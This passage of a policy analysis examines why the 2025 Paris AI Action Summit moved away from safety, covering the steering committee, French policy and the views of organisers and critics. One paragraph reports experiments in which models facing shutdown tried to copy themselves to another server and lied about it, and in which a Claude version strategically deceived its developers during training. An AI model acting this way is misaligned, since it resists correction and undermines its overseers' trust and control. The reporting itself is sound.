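France had consulted thousands of people and organisations about the summit, and some of their ideas seem to have reached the declaration. Nick Moës of The Future Society, a nonprofit that helped run the public consultation, told Transformer that the energy observatory matched recommendations his organisation had received. But the consultation covered the summit's themes, not a draft of the declaration. EU governments had three documented chances to comment on the wording, and there is no similar record for outside groups. The committee's academic and civil society members may have had a chance to comment, if the committee ever discussed a draft. The organisers are not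 known to have replied to TEDIC.

The Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit that campaigns on extreme risks from AI, urged countries not to sign because it found the declaration extremely vague and unambitious, according to CSIS. Free Malaysia Today's *World leaders seek elusive common ground at Paris AI summit* (2025) quotes the institute's head, Max Tegmark, complaining that the leaked draft "fails to even mention" threats to humanity's survival. Neither the draft nor the final declaration mentions such threats.

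The organisers are not known to have replied directly to the institute either. The French government did not respond to Transformer's request for comment on the leaked draft. According to heise online, it tried to play down the declaration's importance after the United States and Britain refused to sign.

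## Did the committee turn the summit away from safety?

The committee probably did not turn the summit away from safety. By late May 2024, before the contact groups had started work, the Paris meeting already had its new name, and Macron had set out the framework that later reappeared in the declaration. The earliest dated mention of the steering committee comes six months after that. The committee may have welcomed the change, and there is no record of a member objecting to it, but the evidence suggests the French government was the main cause.

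### What changed

The summit's title no longer included the word "safety", and the subject became part of one of five themes. Sessions ran in parallel, so a participant could attend all day without hearing safety discussed. The agenda did not mention loss of control, a main subject at Bletchley Park. The organisers planned to review the Frontier AI Safety Commitments from Seoul and to make existing commitments fit with one another and with regulation, but they sought no new promises from AI companies.

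The review could have been substantial, because the companies had made promises to fulfil before the French summit. The British minister Saqib Bhatti told Parliament on 23 May 2024 that leading developers would by then publish frameworks for measuring the risks of their models and state which risks they would not accept, according to the House of Commons' *AI Seoul Summit* (2024). CSIS reports that many of the signatories did so, but none presented its framework in Paris, and they used the stage to show new products instead. No published result of the review is known.

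France was still doing safety work, but had moved most of it away from the leaders. Some of the roughly 100 side events in Paris that week dealt with loss of control, and Yoshua Bengio was constantly at them after the release of the first full International AI Safety Report. *From Safety To Action* (Neuillé, 2025) reports that France announced INESIA, its equivalent of an AI safety institute, on 3 February, a week before the summit.

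### The order of events

If the committee caused the change, it should have been at work before the change happened. The known dates make that unlikely:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| November 2023 | Britain hosts the Bletchley Park summit; Macron decides soon afterwards to hold one in France |
| March 2024 | Bouverot's AI commission delivers its report, and Macron puts her in charge of the summit |
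| 21 May 2024 | Macron presents his AI ambitions at the Élysée |
| 23 May 2024 | Bhatti calls the Paris meeting the "AI action summit" |
| June 2024 | The contact groups start work |
| 19 July 2024 | Bouverot explains why "safety" left the name |
| 24 July 2024 | A Carnegie researcher writes that France has "deprioritized" the risks stressed at Bletchley Park |
| 26 November 2024 | A French note mentions the steering committee, the earliest dated reference found |
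| Early February 2025 | The committee has met five times |

Bhatti's statement contains the earliest known use of the new name, but it may not be the first. He used the name several times without explaining it, so British officials had probably known it for a while.

The date of the committee's first meeting, which is needed to answer this question, is unknown. The committee's stated task was to guide the five contact groups, so it would have had little to do before they existed. An early version of the committee could have met in the spring and proposed the five themes, but there is no record of such a meeting.

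In July, Pouget (2024) judged that France had played down the risks of misuse and loss of control to promote its own vision of openness and innovation. He was writing in *France's AI Summit Is a Chance to Reshape Global Narratives on AI*, a commentary for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a Washington think tank. Bouverot's explanation of the name came out the next day, in the Washington AI Network podcast *Anne Bouverot, President Macron's Special Envoy for AI, calls for action* (2024). Pouget had therefore based his view on France's earlier conduct, and he did not mention a steering committee.

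### French policy

That earlier conduct best explains the change. The French AI commission that Bouverot co-chaired discussed frontier risks, the dangers of the most advanced models, in its March 2024 report. According to Pouget, the commission largely dismissed them as hype and argued that existential risks should not drive policy. It stressed the concentration of power over AI, disruption to jobs, and the loss of languages and cultures instead.

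The commission also suspected that talk of extreme risks helped large American companies, because it justified rules that newcomers would struggle to meet. As an example, it cited an American order that required computing providers to report to the US government when foreigners trained powerful models. The commission called the order an attempt to slow foreign AI development and make economic espionage easier.

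Its members included Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, and Arthur Mensch, the founder of the French developer Mistral, both well-known sceptics of catastrophic risk. Martin Tisné, who went on to lead the summit's public interest track, was also a member. Two of the people who shaped the summit had therefore already worked through these questions together, in a group strongly inclined to doubt catastrophic risk.

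France had acted on similar views in Brussels. It tried, with Germany and Italy, to loosen the EU's AI Act before voting for it. Neuillé reports the argument that strict rules could put Mistral and other promising European companies out of business.

Macron then introduced the summit's main terms. *Macron announces new investments in tech* (Davies, 2024) reports that on 21 May 2024, the day he joined the Seoul summit by video, he told technology leaders at the Élysée that Paris would become "the city of artificial intelligence". The summit's three headings, science, solutions and standards, also date from that week. *Recommandations de FLI pour le Sommet pour l'Action sur l'IA* (Bello, 2025), a set of proposals from the Future of Life Institute, traces them to an Élysée event for French AI specialists, apparently the same gathering. France used the headings again in its November note to its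 EU partners, and they appear in the declaration as its three principles. This is the clearest link between a French decision and the final text, and it predates the contact groups.

French policy toward safety was mixed, though. France had signed the Bletchley Declaration, and in May 2024 it issued a joint declaration with China that, by Neuillé's account, addressed safety and existential risks. Neuillé connects this to Macron's habit of pursuing conflicting aims "en même temps" ("at the same time"). A government with this record could have included a session on loss of control in a broad summit, so its earlier policy explains the summit's general direction better than it explains the lack of such a session.

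### Pressure from members

Alternatively, governments on the committee may have pushed for a wider agenda. Bouverot told the Washington AI Network (2024) that people everywhere she travelled asked for help with access to computing power, data and practical training, which she called "a very loud and clear message". She had met representatives of India, a known committee member, the day before.

Her account is plausible, since most countries have no large AI developers and worry about being left out. But it comes from the person running the summit, who had good reason to present its agenda as a response to demand. It also describes conversations around the world, not a discussion in the committee. By the time she gave this account, the name had been in use for at least eight weeks.

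A country that wants computing power may still want the summit to discuss loss of control of AI. Demand for access can explain why France added public interest AI, but not why the trust track had so little to do with safety, the subject that had started the series of summits.

Members could still have influenced the details. Bouverot described July 2024 as a "consultative phase", in which her team was gathering ideas from governments, companies and unions. If the committee affected the agenda at all, it probably did so during this phase, within themes that France had already chosen.

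### A change in the wider debate

Bouverot attributed the summit's change of focus to a shift in the global debate. "We didn't make that change in the global discourse," she said in an interview shortly before the summit, adding that the organisers were happy with the new conversation. In her view, the Bletchley Park summit had taken place at the height of the excitement over ChatGPT, during "a bit of a science fiction moment".

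There is some evidence for this. Some headlines in 2023 had called the British summit a waste of time or "doom-obsessed". On its opening day Kamala Harris, then the American vice president, asked in a London speech whether it was not existential for an elderly man to lose his health care because of a faulty algorithm. South Korea then dropped "safety" from the name of its own summit and, as Pouget notes, added innovation and inclusion as central themes. The trend also continued after Paris, with Britain renaming its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute within days.

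The Seoul summit is also the best evidence against this explanation. Despite the new name, governments there agreed to work on thresholds for severe risks, and Bhatti listed AI's "potential ability to evade human oversight" among the dangers the thresholds could cover. South Korea had broadened the agenda while keeping loss of control on it, and France could have done the same nine months later.

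The change of government in Washington came too late to have much effect on the summit's focus. Donald Trump won the presidency in November 2024, after France had chosen the summit's name and five themes, although CSIS describes his administration as clearly agreeing with Macron's emphasis on opportunity over risk. According to the Assemblée nationale, when a deputy suggested that the wording of a session echoed the new administration's, Bouverot replied that the organisers had chosen the titles well before the previous two weeks, and not for political reasons.

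The changing debate made France's choice easier to defend, and demand from poorer countries gave France a good reason for it. But neither forced France to make that choice, and both could have influenced France without a steering committee.

### The organisers' case

Whoever was responsible for the change, some of the organisers' reasons for it were good. Bouverot told the Washington AI Network that a focus on safety tends to keep people from being "on the front foot". She wanted a conversation for everyone instead of "the happy few". Bletchley Park had room for about 100 people from 30 countries, while Paris drew more than 1,000 participants from over 100 countries. She doubted that a summit about testing frontier models would mean much to ordinary citizens, and wanted to show them how AI could help with cancer, education and climate change.

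Bouverot also said that after two summits, governments should stop "just doing incremental voluntary commitments" and act. She largely agreed when the interviewer pointed out that nobody checks a voluntary promise. She proposed technical standards instead, with public information on how well each company met them. She also wanted test results published, except those that concerned national security.

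This argument is stronger than the one about the name, because a promise that outsiders can check is worth more than another one they can't. But France stopped asking for new promises, and no source found shows that the summit replaced them with a checkable standard for the most advanced models.

Bouverot said of loss of control, "There's no evidence of that risk today." She said the organisers wanted to work from whatever level of scientific consensus existed, and could not solve everything.

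Some researchers outside the French government agreed that the Bletchley Park summit had the wrong priorities. Sandra Wachter, an Oxford professor of technology and regulation who attended, called its focus on existential risk "really problematic". Margaret Mitchell, chief AI ethics scientist at the AI platform Hugging Face, said that talk of existential risk had drowned out other concerns and that much of it gave policymakers little they could act on now. These researchers worried about harms AI was already causing, such as biased algorithms and disinformation.

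Their argument supports a wider agenda, but the summit only partly delivered the one they wanted. Two present concerns, work and energy use, received new observatories, but bias received much less attention. The *Artificial Intelligence Action Summit Press Kit* has one sentence promising discussion of ethics and discrimination, and the only risks the declaration names are those to the integrity of information. Much of the attention that had gone to extreme risks went to AI's benefits and to investment rather than to the people AI was already harming.

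### The critics' case

Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist and co-author of a standard AI textbook, said that people concerned about safety believed France had "downgraded" it. He read this as a signal that France would not over-regulate or place obligations on companies that wanted to do business there. Andrea Miotti, head of the nonprofit Control AI, which campaigns against existential risks from AI, thought the organisers were turning a safety summit into "a French industry fair". The summit's programme included a business day at Station F, France's largest start-up hub.

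The organisers were open about the commercial motive. Bouverot told the Assemblée nationale that the summit had a "clear" economic objective, to put France and Europe on the world map of AI. France announced more than €109 billion in investment commitments. Russell and Miotti were right about the motive, but a government can want investment and also believe, as Bouverot seems to have, that fears about loss of control are premature.

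Bengio disputed that belief, saying there was "very strong, clear, and simple evidence" that developers were building systems with goals of their own. Two results from December 2024 support him. In a test by the evaluation group Apollo Research, leading models that faced shutdown in a fictional scenario tried to copy themselves to another server, and sometimes lied about it afterwards. Researchers from Anthropic and the nonprofit Redwood Research found that a version of Claude, Anthropic's model, strategically deceived its developers during training.

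These were experiments, and the attempts at copying failed. They do not contradict Bouverot if she meant only that no AI system had escaped human control in the real world. But she said there was no evidence of a risk, which was already wrong at the time.

Her deeper disagreement with Bengio was about how much evidence a government needs before it acts. She wanted to start from scientific consensus. Bengio accepted that experts disagreed widely about how likely losing control was, but argued for the precautionary principle, under which governments take preventive measures against a severe danger before scientists agree on it. Governments have applied it to the environment and human cloning. On this view, the lack of consensus was a reason to put the subject on the agenda. Bengio has the stronger argument here, because discussing a risk requires very little of a summit.

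Bengio wanted to keep the rest of the programme and said he embraced the organisers' concern for poorer countries "completely". Bello's proposals for the Future of Life Institute similarly combined an independent foundation for public interest AI with three additions on safety: a discussion between independent experts about loss of control, a live demonstration of dangerous capabilities, and a joint test of one advanced model by two countries' safety institutes. The institute published these proposals four days before the summit, far too late to change the programme, but it had sent the organisers an earlier set in November.

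Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, called the summit a "missed opportunity", according to CSIS. Anthropic sells advanced AI, so commercial interest alone cannot explain who supported or opposed the new agenda.

Markus Anderljung of the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation, proposed combining the two agendas by having countries commit to good safety practice in return for help with AI. He also wanted more companies to sign the Seoul commitments, particularly in China, and some means of holding signatories to them, because "commitments without follow-ups might just be empty words". The countries most in need of help are rarely the ones building dangerous models, which weakens the proposal. It would still have given the public interest and trust tracks a reason to work together, but there is no sign that the organisers tried it.

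### After Paris

Bouverot gave a keynote at India's AI Impact Summit in New Delhi on 20 February 2026. The transcript in Digital Watch's *Building Trusted AI at Scale* (2026) shows that her emphasis had changed little. She spoke about health, data sharing, research, AI for the common good and energy use, and her examples included a phone app that listens to a cough for signs of tuberculosis. She discussed safety last, mainly as protecting children through age checks and action against cyberbullying, and did not mention loss of control. The Paris committee had no known part in the Indian summit, so her priorities evidently did not depend on the committee.
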